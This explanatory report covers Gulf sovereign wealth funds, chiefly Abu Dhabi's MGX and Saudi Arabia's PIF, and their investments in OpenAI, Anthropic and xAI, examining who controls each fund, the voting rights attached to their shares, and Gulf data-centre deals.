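# Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds and Frontier AI: Leaders, Investments and the Dispute over Their Role

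## The funds, their leaders and who controls them

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. In the Gulf, the money comes largely from oil and gas. When a government earns more from exports than it spends, it puts part of the surplus into the fund, which buys shares, bonds, property and whole companies so that the country will still have an income when oil and gas production declines. Saudi Arabia has the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Qatar the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Kuwait the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA). Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates that form the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has several funds. In the past few years, some of these funds have become important backers of the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

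The labs turn to these funds because developing AI is so expensive. Training large models and building the data centres and chip supply behind them takes tens of billions of dollars, which keeps pushing the industry towards larger pools of capital, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. AI companies had raised $416.6 billion in 2026 by the start of July, nearly double the total for all of 2025, according to Dealroom figures in Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Just over half of that came from three funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed valuation. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May.

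Very few private investors can put several billion dollars into one young company and wait years for a return. A pension fund has pensions to pay, and a venture capital fund has to repay its investors after a fixed term. A state fund has a single owner that can usually wait, unless the oil price falls.

### Managers, chairmen and rulers

The person who negotiates a Gulf fund's deals seldom controls the fund. A professional manager finds the investments and runs the staff. The manager answers to a board, often chaired by a senior member of the ruling family, and the board answers to the ruler, who can replace any of them.

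On 30 January 2026, an Abu Dhabi government council folded all of the sovereign wealth fund ADQ into L'imad, a holding company only a few months old. ADQ was founded in 2018 and had more than $263 billion in assets, according to The National (2026), including Etihad Airways and the company that owns the UAE's nuclear plant. Its chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, who was still leading its board meetings on 19 December 2025 (ADQ, 2025). Its chief executive, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, left for Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager, the day before the council's decision. L'imad's chairman is Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) noted that the announcement of the transfer did not name Sheikh Tahnoon.

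The Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which made this change, supervises all the emirate's main investment entities. The law that created it makes the ruler of Abu Dhabi its chairman and the crown prince his deputy, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. The ruler is Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, who is also the UAE's president. The Circuit's *L'Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds* lists the entities under the council as the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), Mubadala, L'imad and the state oil company, ADNOC. Formally, the council needed only one resolution to end a $263 billion fund, regardless of who chaired the fund.

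### Sheikh Tahnoon and the Abu Dhabi funds

Sheikh Tahnoon lost ADQ but kept most of his other positions. He was still deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser when he visited the emir of Qatar in mid-November 2026 (Gulf Times, *HH the Amir receives Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi*, 2026). He chaired a board meeting of MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, in October (Al Bayan, *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»*, 2026) and one of ADIA in late November (Al Bayan, *توسيع الذكاء الاصطناعي في أعمال «أبوظبي للاستثمار»*, 2026). He also chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and data centre company whose chief executive is Peng Xiao, and the council that writes the emirate's AI policy. The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes the council as responsible for strategy on research, infrastructure and investment.

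Sheikh Tahnoon also holds a less visible post as chair of the Investment Affairs Council, which sits under the Supreme Council. Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Investment Affairs Council reviewed the first-quarter results of ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and ADNOC, the investments made so far that year and the deals still in progress. He therefore still sees the results of the company that absorbed his old fund. Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Investment Affairs Council* (2025) shows that he was already chairing the council a year earlier, so the post was not compensation for losing the fund. Reviewing results does not give him a veto, and final approval of policy rests with the Supreme Council and therefore with his brother.

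| Sheikh Tahnoon's post | Dates | Source for the latest date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE national security adviser | From 2016; in post November 2026 | Gulf Times |
| Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | From March 2023; in post November 2026 | Gulf Times |
| Chairman, ADIA | From March 2023; in post November 2026 | Al Bayan |
| Chairman, MGX | From March 2024; in post October 2026 | Al Bayan |
| Chairman, Investment Affairs Council | By June 2025; in post June 2026 | Al Bayan |
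| Chairman, International Holding Company, a listed conglomerate | In post January 2026 | Semafor |
| Chairman, ADQ | Until January 2026 | Semafor |

ADIA is by far the largest of these funds, at about $1 trillion, and its managing director is another brother, Sheikh Hamed bin Zayed. It invests in shares, bonds, property, infrastructure and private companies around the world. Technology is a major theme for the fund in 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Adia says tech remains major investment theme*), but it is one theme in a very broad portfolio, and Abu Dhabi has made its large, deliberate investments in the labs through MGX. After the November board meeting, Sheikh Tahnoon wrote on X that the directors had discussed using AI more widely in ADIA's own analysis and investment management.

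Mubadala, a $385 billion fund, has the longer record in technology. Khaldoon Al Mubarak has managed it since the 2000s. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice president and another of the president's brothers, has chaired its board since 2023. Mubadala's interest in AI grew out of its investments in chips. It was an important investor in the American chip designer AMD and in 2009 created GlobalFoundries, one of the world's larger chip manufacturers, according to G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. It later built up Khazna, a data centre company, with G42. Al Mubarak's view of AI has to be inferred mainly from this record, which suggests he wants to own the hardware as well as the software.

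He is also vice-chairman of MGX, and Varghese's *Abu Dhabi names board for new sovereign investment firm L'IMAD* lists him as a director of L'imad. Jassem Al Zaabi, L'imad's managing director and chief executive, sits on the boards of both MGX and ADIA. Counting Abu Dhabi's funds as independent investors therefore greatly overstates the number of decision-makers. Even Lunate, which manages about $115 billion and has invested in OpenAI, started with ADQ and Chimera Investment as its anchor investors, and Semafor connects both of those to Sheikh Tahnoon.

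### MGX and its $49 billion fund

MGX is the Abu Dhabi investment body that matters most to the labs. Officials conceived it in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a worldwide scramble, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). In January 2024 the president created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon. In March the council announced MGX, with Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman and Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. He therefore heads the council that makes the policy, the company that invests under it, and G42. MGX's opening capital was new money from Abu Dhabi's government, according to the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX*. Its remit covers AI infrastructure, semiconductors, and AI models and applications.

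Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi runs MGX day to day as managing director and chief executive. He previously led direct investments at Mubadala, and before that was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, according to Abu Dhabi Investment Council's *Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi*. The biography also lists him as chairman of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and a former director of the chip designer AMD. The other directors at the October 2026 meeting were Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao and the lawyer Martin Edelman.

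Both leaders describe AI as an opportunity. When MGX launched, Sheikh Tahnoon called it a "national champion" and said its purpose was "accelerating AI's responsible and inclusive development for the benefit of humanity". Al Idrissi argued in October 2026 that a shortage of intelligence no longer holds humanity back, and that the pace of progress will depend on how responsibly people use the new abilities. In these statements, neither man explained how to judge whether AI is being developed or used responsibly, or named a danger that would make MGX turn down an investment. It would be unwise to infer a position on AI safety from such remarks.

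On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that its first fund, MGX Fund I, had closed at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target. The fund is legally separate from the company. *MGX Fund ILP*, its entry in the public register of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's financial free zone, lists it as a private limited partnership established on 8 May 2024 and managed by MGX Fund Management Limited. Investors in a limited partnership promise a sum, pay it in when the manager asks for it, and share in the profits and losses, but the manager chooses the investments. The $49 billion is the total of these promises, which Chowdhry's *MGX Confirms Fund I Closes At $49 Billion* calls commitments, rather than the amount paid in or invested. By the time it closed, the fund had invested in 14 companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX.

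MGX described the investors in its AI fund as institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, in a statement quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, cites Bloomberg and lists regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and large institutions. Neither account breaks down the total, so it is unclear how much of the money is Abu Dhabi's own. "Outside" money is also not necessarily private, since it can include money from a neighbouring state's sovereign wealth fund.

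The fundraising was a less sudden break with the past than Dina suggests. Abu Dhabi has traditionally sent its own capital abroad, but the partnership began two months after MGX did, which fits the account in 卜's article that MGX's founders designed it from the start as a global asset manager.

A fund like ADIA invests the state's money and answers to the state. As a manager, MGX also owes duties to outside investors, who will eventually want their money back. In October its board discussed ways of using some existing holdings to provide cash to investors early, which is rarely an issue when the government is the only investor. Outside investors may also expect regular accounts and a commercial reason for each deal, which would limit how far a chairman can use the fund for diplomacy.

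But the arrangement also gives Abu Dhabi control over more than its own money. By managing other investors' commitments alongside its own, it decides where all of the money goes while bearing only part of any loss. A Canadian or Korean pension fund in such a partnership would share in the returns on OpenAI stock but have no say in whether the partnership bought it. I think this matters more to who controls the capital than the fund's record size does.

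### Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund

The line of control is shorter in Saudi Arabia, which has no equivalent of Abu Dhabi's councils and brothers with overlapping authority. PIF's governor manages the fund and makes proposals to a board chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, which decides on them. The crown prince became chairman in 2015, and in the same year Yasir Al-Rumayyan, a banker who had run the Riyadh investment firm Saudi Fransi Capital, became governor. In 2019 Al-Rumayyan also became chairman of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, whose dividends help to pay for PIF's investments.

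At a conference in Miami in February 2024, Al-Rumayyan presented Saudi Arabia as a natural hub for AI outside the United States, citing its energy supply, funds and political will. PIF's strategy follows the same reasoning and puts building an industry at home ahead of acquiring stakes abroad. Its main instrument is HUMAIN, the AI company it launched in May 2025. *PIF accelerates Saudi Arabia's global AI leadership through strategic investments and infrastructure* (2026), a Saudi state news agency account published by Arab News, describes technology as a national industry that should attract domestic and foreign capital under Vision 2030, the crown prince's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. Because this is the government's account of its own ambitions, it is better evidence of the plan than of the results.

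The same programme limits what PIF can spend on AI. The fund had more than $900 billion in assets at the end of 2024, but much of that is invested in Saudi companies and in vast building projects that still need money and are hard to sell. PIF cut the value of those projects by about $8 billion in its 2024 accounts. In October 2024 Al-Rumayyan said the fund aimed to cut international investments to between 18% and 20% of its total, from 30% in 2020. A stake in an American lab has to compete with other foreign investments for that smaller share, whereas a data centre near Riyadh counts as domestic investment and serves Vision 2030 directly.

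### Qatar and Kuwait

The other two funds play a smaller part in AI. Mohammed Al-Sowaidi succeeded Mansoor Al-Mahmoud as chief executive of QIA in November 2024, when Al-Mahmoud became Qatar's health minister. Al-Sowaidi had previously overseen the fund's investments in the Americas, where the labs are based. QIA joined one of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2025.

Kuwait's KIA is more cautious and more bureaucratic. The 1982 law that established it makes the finance minister chair of the board, and its main task is to look after a reserve for future generations. Its best-known AI commitment is to the data centre partnership that BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX set up in 2024, which it joined in 2025.

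## Shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the rights they carry

MGX has invested in all three labs. In 2026 it took part in four of their private funding rounds: OpenAI's $122 billion round, Anthropic's rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion, and a $20 billion round at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most of this money must have come from other investors, because the rounds total $237 billion, almost five times what investors have promised to MGX's first fund. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) covers all four rounds but does not give the amount MGX invested in any of them.

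A fund that joins a funding round buys some of the new shares. A fund that leads or co-leads the round also helps set the price and terms, and usually buys one of the larger portions. Neither role reveals what percentage of the company the fund ends up owning. All the investors in Anthropic's $65 billion round together bought only 6.7% of the company, which the deal valued at $965 billion, and dozens of investors can share a round of that size. Votes and board seats depend on the terms of the shares and the company's charter, so two investors with the same percentage can have very different powers.

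Less is known about Gulf stakes in OpenAI than about those in Anthropic or xAI. MGX has kept buying as the price rose, and the $122 billion round, which it co-led, was its fifth follow-on investment in the company. The Abu Dhabi manager Lunate also owns OpenAI stock. Neither firm's percentage stake is public. OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus for a stock market listing in June 2026, but the submission was confidential.

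### Anthropic before and after its listing

MGX already owned Anthropic shares when it co-led the $30 billion round in February 2026, which valued the company at $380 billion. It also joined the $65 billion round in May, for which Anthropic named the American investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital as leads. In November MGX bought more shares in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO).

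QIA first invested in Anthropic in 2025 and has invested again at least twice. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists both QIA and MGX among the investors in the February round, and Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* covers QIA's May investment. Neither source gives the amount invested. QIA may own several billion dollars of Anthropic stock or a good deal less, so the number of rounds it joined doesn't show whether its stake is larger than MGX's. In 2024, Mubadala also bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX.

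Anthropic (2026) reported that investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the IPO at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of those shares, so very few of the early backers cashed in their gains at that point. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November, and the shares closed that day at $97.17.

### MGX's $20 billion gain

After the first day's trading, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic. This is the increase in the value of MGX's unsold holding over what it paid, so the holding itself was worth more than $20 billion.

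The $20 billion figure sets a minimum for the size of MGX's stake. The gain equals the number of shares multiplied by the difference between the market price, $97.17, and the average price MGX paid. If MGX had paid nothing, it would have needed about 206 million shares ($20 billion ÷ $97.17) to make that gain. It did pay something, so it must own more. Anthropic's fully diluted valuation, which counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive, was just under $1.8 trillion at the first day's close, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). At that valuation, 206 million shares are about 1.1% of the company.

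How much more MGX owns depends on when it bought. If its average purchase was at the February valuation of $380 billion, roughly a fifth of the valuation at the first close, about four-fifths of the holding's value would be gain, and the holding would be worth about $25 billion, or 1.4% of Anthropic. If the average was closer to May's $965 billion, the holding would be worth about $43 billion. Both estimates would be somewhat higher if they accounted for the new shares Anthropic issued along the way. The higher estimate looks unlikely because MGX would have had to spend about $23 billion on Anthropic. That is nearly half of what investors have committed to its first fund, which has many other investments, although MGX also has capital outside the fund. The spokesperson also told Bloomberg that buying over several rounds had kept the average entry valuation attractive, which fits the lower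 estimate better.

A stake of about $25 billion would put MGX level with two American venture capital firms, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, which each held about that much at the end of the first week, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). MGX's $20 billion is a gain, while their $25 billion is the total value of each stake, so the figures don't show that MGX owns less. *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (界面, 2026), from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, ranks MGX among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, but excludes the founders and strategic shareholders. The exclusion matters a great deal because Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus.

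The gain also began to shrink within a day. On 20 November the shares closed at $88.91, down $8.26, a loss of $1.7 billion on 206 million shares. MGX lost more than that because it holds more than 206 million shares.

### How shares in xAI became shares in SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and is now its only shareholder. Investors in xAI received SpaceX shares in exchange, and SpaceX went public on 12 June at $135 a share.

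HUMAIN, PIF's AI company, put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round shortly before SpaceX took over xAI. Argaam's *HUMAIN invests $3B in xAI, converts stake into SpaceX shares* (2026) describes HUMAIN as a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI after the round. That description no longer applied once the stake was converted into SpaceX shares. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service, estimated in June that those shares could be worth up to $4 billion, which is about 0.2% of SpaceX's valuation of roughly $1.77 trillion when it went public.

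Kingdom Holding came to own SpaceX shares through Twitter and xAI. It is a listed Saudi investment company controlled by Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, so it is not a sovereign wealth fund, although PIF owns 16.87% of it. Fortune (2026) reports that the prince kept his Twitter shares when Musk bought the social network. Musk later merged the network, by then called X, into xAI, which then became part of SpaceX. Kingdom Holding disclosed to the Saudi stock exchange that it owned 42.4 million SpaceX shares, or 0.34% of the company, worth $6.83 billion at the close of the first day of trading (Arab News, *Kingdom Holding's SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO*, 2026). This is one of the few Gulf holdings for which the owner has disclosed an exact percentage.

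MGX joined the same $20 billion round as HUMAIN, and QIA has also invested in xAI, so both presumably received SpaceX shares too. MGX's directors reviewed its SpaceX investment in October.

### Did Gulf funds buy into the SpaceX listing?

Two days before SpaceX began trading, Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) reported that PIF and KIA had each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares, and that QIA was likely to make a large commitment. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The banks running a popular listing often allocate investors fewer shares than they ordered, a point 杨 (2026) made about this sale in *SpaceX IPO遭中东资本疯抢*. KIA's purchase is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, as is any purchase by QIA in the IPO.

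PIF certainly owns shares in SpaceX. Large investors in American markets must report their listed US shares every quarter, and PIF's filing for 30 June showed more than 154 million SpaceX shares worth $26.34 billion. Gad (2026), in *PIF holds $26.3bn stake in SpaceX as of end of June*, called this a new investment. The stake was new to the filing, but PIF may have bought some or all of it earlier, because these reports exclude shares held before a company is listed.

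PIF very likely held some of its SpaceX shares before the listing. An order of $5 billion, the top of Bloomberg's range, would have bought about 37 million shares at $135. HUMAIN's shares, if PIF included them, might account for another 30 million. That leaves nearly 90 million shares, worth about $15 billion at the end of June, unaccounted for. PIF could have bought them on the market in the 18 days after trading began, but a fund that was cutting back its foreign investments is unlikely to have spent so much so quickly. 杨's article offers a simpler explanation, that PIF, QIA and Abu Dhabi funds had all held SpaceX stock from before the listing. The filing cannot confirm this. Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, told The Express Tribune (2026) that it was very hard to work out from these reports which institutions had owned shares before the IPO.

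The reported orders for SpaceX's share sale do not support the claim in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street's Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) that Gulf investors were its "backbone". If PIF and KIA had each received a full $5 billion, they would have supplied 13% of the $75 billion that SpaceX set out to raise. The same amount from QIA would have brought the Gulf share to 20%. That is a large contribution from three funds, but 杨 reported that some single investors elsewhere had ordered more than $10 billion each.

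PIF holds about 1.2% of SpaceX, judging by the total implied by Musk's filing. The value of its shares has been volatile. They would have been worth about $4.5 billion less than on 30 June at the lower price of about $141 that The Express Tribune used in its August comparison.

| Investor | Company | How it acquired the shares | Known size of the holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | Several rounds; co-led the $122 billion round | Unknown |
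| Lunate | OpenAI | Private investment | Unknown |
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led the $30 billion round, joined the $65 billion round, bought in the IPO | At least 206 million shares, about 1.1% |
| QIA | Anthropic | Rounds in 2025 and 2026 | Unknown |
| MGX | SpaceX | Joined xAI's $20 billion round | Unknown |
| QIA | SpaceX | Invested in xAI; possible IPO purchase | Unknown |
| HUMAIN | SpaceX | Put $3 billion into xAI | Up to $4 billion in June 2026, about 0.2% |
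| Kingdom Holding | SpaceX | Twitter stake that passed through X and xAI | 42.4 million shares, 0.34% |
| PIF | SpaceX | Probably early shares as well as the IPO | Over 154 million shares, about 1.2%, on 30 June 2026 |
| KIA | SpaceX | Ordered $1 billion to $5 billion in the IPO | Unknown |

The holdings in the table overlap. PIF owns HUMAIN and part of Kingdom Holding, and its quarterly filing may include HUMAIN's shares, so adding up the Saudi rows would count some stock twice.

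### Votes and board seats at Anthropic

Anthropic designed its unusually complicated share structure to keep outside investors from controlling the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US markets regulator in October, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
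| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to hold it to its stated public purpose. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The other three are elected by general vote, and the founders can decide all three alone because their single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote.

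Holders of Class A shares divide the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, so an investor with 2% of Class A has just under 1% of the total. MGX would probably have slightly less. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company's stock in Class N, so if all of MGX's shares are Class A, its minimum stake of 1.1% of the company equals roughly 1.6% of Class A and 0.8% of the general vote. Even this overstates its influence, since no combination of Class A holders can outvote a united group of founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

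The shares MGX bought in Anthropic's IPO are Class A, the only class Anthropic sold to the public. MGX's earlier shares, and QIA's, are probably Class A as well. Anthropic says Class N holders are "primarily" its business partners, and the seven buyers of Class N shares alongside the IPO were chip and computing companies such as Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft. But "primarily" does not exclude other investors, and neither Gulf fund appears to have confirmed which class it holds.

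The difference matters little for now, but it would matter in two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their Class F share, it follows the split among the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. An investor with 2% of Class A would then in effect have 2% of the general vote instead of 1%. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, and candidates would have reason to seek the support of a state fund with a large block. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a Gulf fund could also gain votes by buying stock from Amazon or Google.

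None of this would give outside shareholders a majority of the board, because the trust would still choose four directors. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Gulf investors have no part in that procedure.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

Outside investors have even less power at SpaceX. Musk owned 48.4% of the shares on 30 June but has had more than 82% of the votes since the IPO, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). If the remaining votes, less than 18%, were spread evenly across the other shares, PIF's $26 billion holding would carry about 0.4% of all votes.

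A seat on SpaceX's board depends more on Musk's trust than on the size of an investment. Antonio Gracias, the founder of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, sits on the board and controls a 4% economic stake through his funds, according to Bloomberg's *Gracias' Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). He has backed the company for more than a decade and is a long-standing ally of Musk, who has enough votes to choose the directors. PIF's stake is more than a quarter the size of the one Gracias controls, but its shares do not entitle it to proportionate access.

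Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of the company in which investors own shares, so even a very large shareholding does not by itself bring a board seat. Less is public about the detailed terms of investment. Investors in private rounds often sign agreements that give them regular financial information or let them send a non-voting observer to board meetings. MGX could have such rights at OpenAI without any public record of them. It has invested there repeatedly and co-led the largest round, which would have put it in a good position to ask for them.

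Contracts can also give a company influence over a lab. Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, but they and its other suppliers have contracts that govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent. Zinner points out that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

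## Chips, data centres and service contracts

A lab that gives Gulf investors no say in its affairs may still run its models in Gulf data centres. One company can own the data centre, another can own the chips, and a third can hold a contract to use them, while all three must obey the laws of the host state. The three companies and the state each have a different kind of power over the lab.

| Position | What it allows | What it does not bring by itself |
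|---|---|---|
| Owning the building | Choosing tenants, setting rent, controlling power, cooling and entry | Access to the tenants' software |
| Hosting it on national territory | Regulation, court orders, cutting power, seizing hardware | A usable copy of an encrypted model |
| Owning the chips | Choosing who rents them and reusing them when a contract ends | The data of a customer who holds the encryption keys |
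| A right to use the chips | Running models, up to the amount in the contract | Any claim on the hardware afterwards |

Cutting the power would be the simplest way for a host state to pressure a lab, because the state can give orders to the grid operator whatever the contracts say. Work at the site would stop, and the lab would have to move it elsewhere or do without. But the state would gain no access to the lab's models, and it would frighten other foreign tenants. Seizing the hardware would give the state working chips but probably no more after that, because Washington could block further exports. The manufacturers could also withhold repairs and software updates.

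Copying of a stored model is harder to prevent. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a usable copy can run it without the lab's permission. A lab can encrypt the weights on disk, which makes a stolen drive useless without the keys, but the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. Newer chips can encrypt data on its way in and out of the processor. This protects well against a prying technician, but less well against a state with physical access, plenty of time and perhaps a recruited employee. The security risk depends more on what a lab stores in the Gulf than on how many gigawatts it uses there.

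### Stargate UAE

Stargate began as an American project. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres in the United States over four years. MGX joined them as an initial equity investor, but the announcement did not include the size of its contribution.

G42 is building Stargate UAE, a separate project in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The project is the first phase of a larger campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). MGX's investment in the American venture does not make it an owner of the Abu Dhabi site. The two projects are linked by a deal between the governments, in which the UAE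 agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other advanced technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report.

The planned Abu Dhabi campus would have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, including a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Only a small part of this is close to operating. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was expected to open at the end of the year. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the cluster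 and 4% of the campus, were still expected to start in 2026.

Much of the capacity seems intended for customers in and around the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. G42's Peng Xiao wants to sell AI services abroad as well. If OpenAI uses the site mainly to serve such customers, losing it would disrupt the company's business in the region more than its training of new models.

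### Abu Dhabi becomes an OpenAI customer

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI signed four agreements. *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a government project to turn regulations into a form AI systems can read. OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against the rules, and the officials make the final decisions. A pilot is already running on food imports.

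Under another agreement, Mubadala will use AI from OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to find investments and assess their risks. Inception42 also signed a five-year deal with OpenAI to supply its models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. The remaining agreement concerns energy.

Mubadala is therefore a customer of OpenAI as well as a founding partner of MGX, one of OpenAI's shareholders. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were also discussing a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Abu Dhabi could press OpenAI by withholding contracts or investment, without using shareholder votes. OpenAI gains some leverage too, because a government that builds its permit system around one company's models will find them awkward to replace.

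The food import pilot is also relevant to the security of the models, because it runs on chips in data centres inside the UAE, through what Stanciuc calls OpenAI's local inference service. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, which requires the model's weights to be on the machines doing the work. The weights of at least one OpenAI model are therefore very likely already in the country, whatever the state of the new campus.

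### HUMAIN's targets, chips and customers

Saudi Arabia wants HUMAIN to own data centres at home and sell their computing power. In September 2026 the company was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026). Less than two months later, Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) gave the 2030 target as 3 gigawatts. HUMAIN may have raised its target or counted capacity differently. Even the lower 2030 target is about four times the total capacity of Saudi Arabia's data centres in early 2026, which was 467 megawatts.

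HUMAIN buys chips from both main American designers, AMD and Nvidia. Systems with AMD chips and Cisco networking were serving customers by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, HUMAIN announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, about 27,000 chips. It planned to start installing them in the last quarter of the year and to add a newer generation in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the supporting equipment. At that ratio, 3 gigawatts would power about 960,000 chips.

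An unnamed American customer is due to get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer might be xAI, in which HUMAIN invested before SpaceX took it over. HUMAIN and xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Hancock lists xAI among HUMAIN's partners but describes no working xAI site.

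Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of HUMAIN at the start of November 2026, and PIF kept 51%. The deal involved about $2.6 billion in cash contributions during the year, and Aramco also transferred AI and digital assets. Aramco expects to use HUMAIN's computing in its own operations, so it would be a customer as well as an owner. It is hardly an outside investor, though, because it is the state oil company and PIF's governor is its chairman. Infra, the lender in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), is also tied to the state, as the kingdom's own infrastructure fund.

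HUMAIN is now seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data centre fund, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF wants its companies to rely less on state money. He also saw a problem with the timing of a 2029 listing, because HUMAIN would still have most of its building costs ahead of it.

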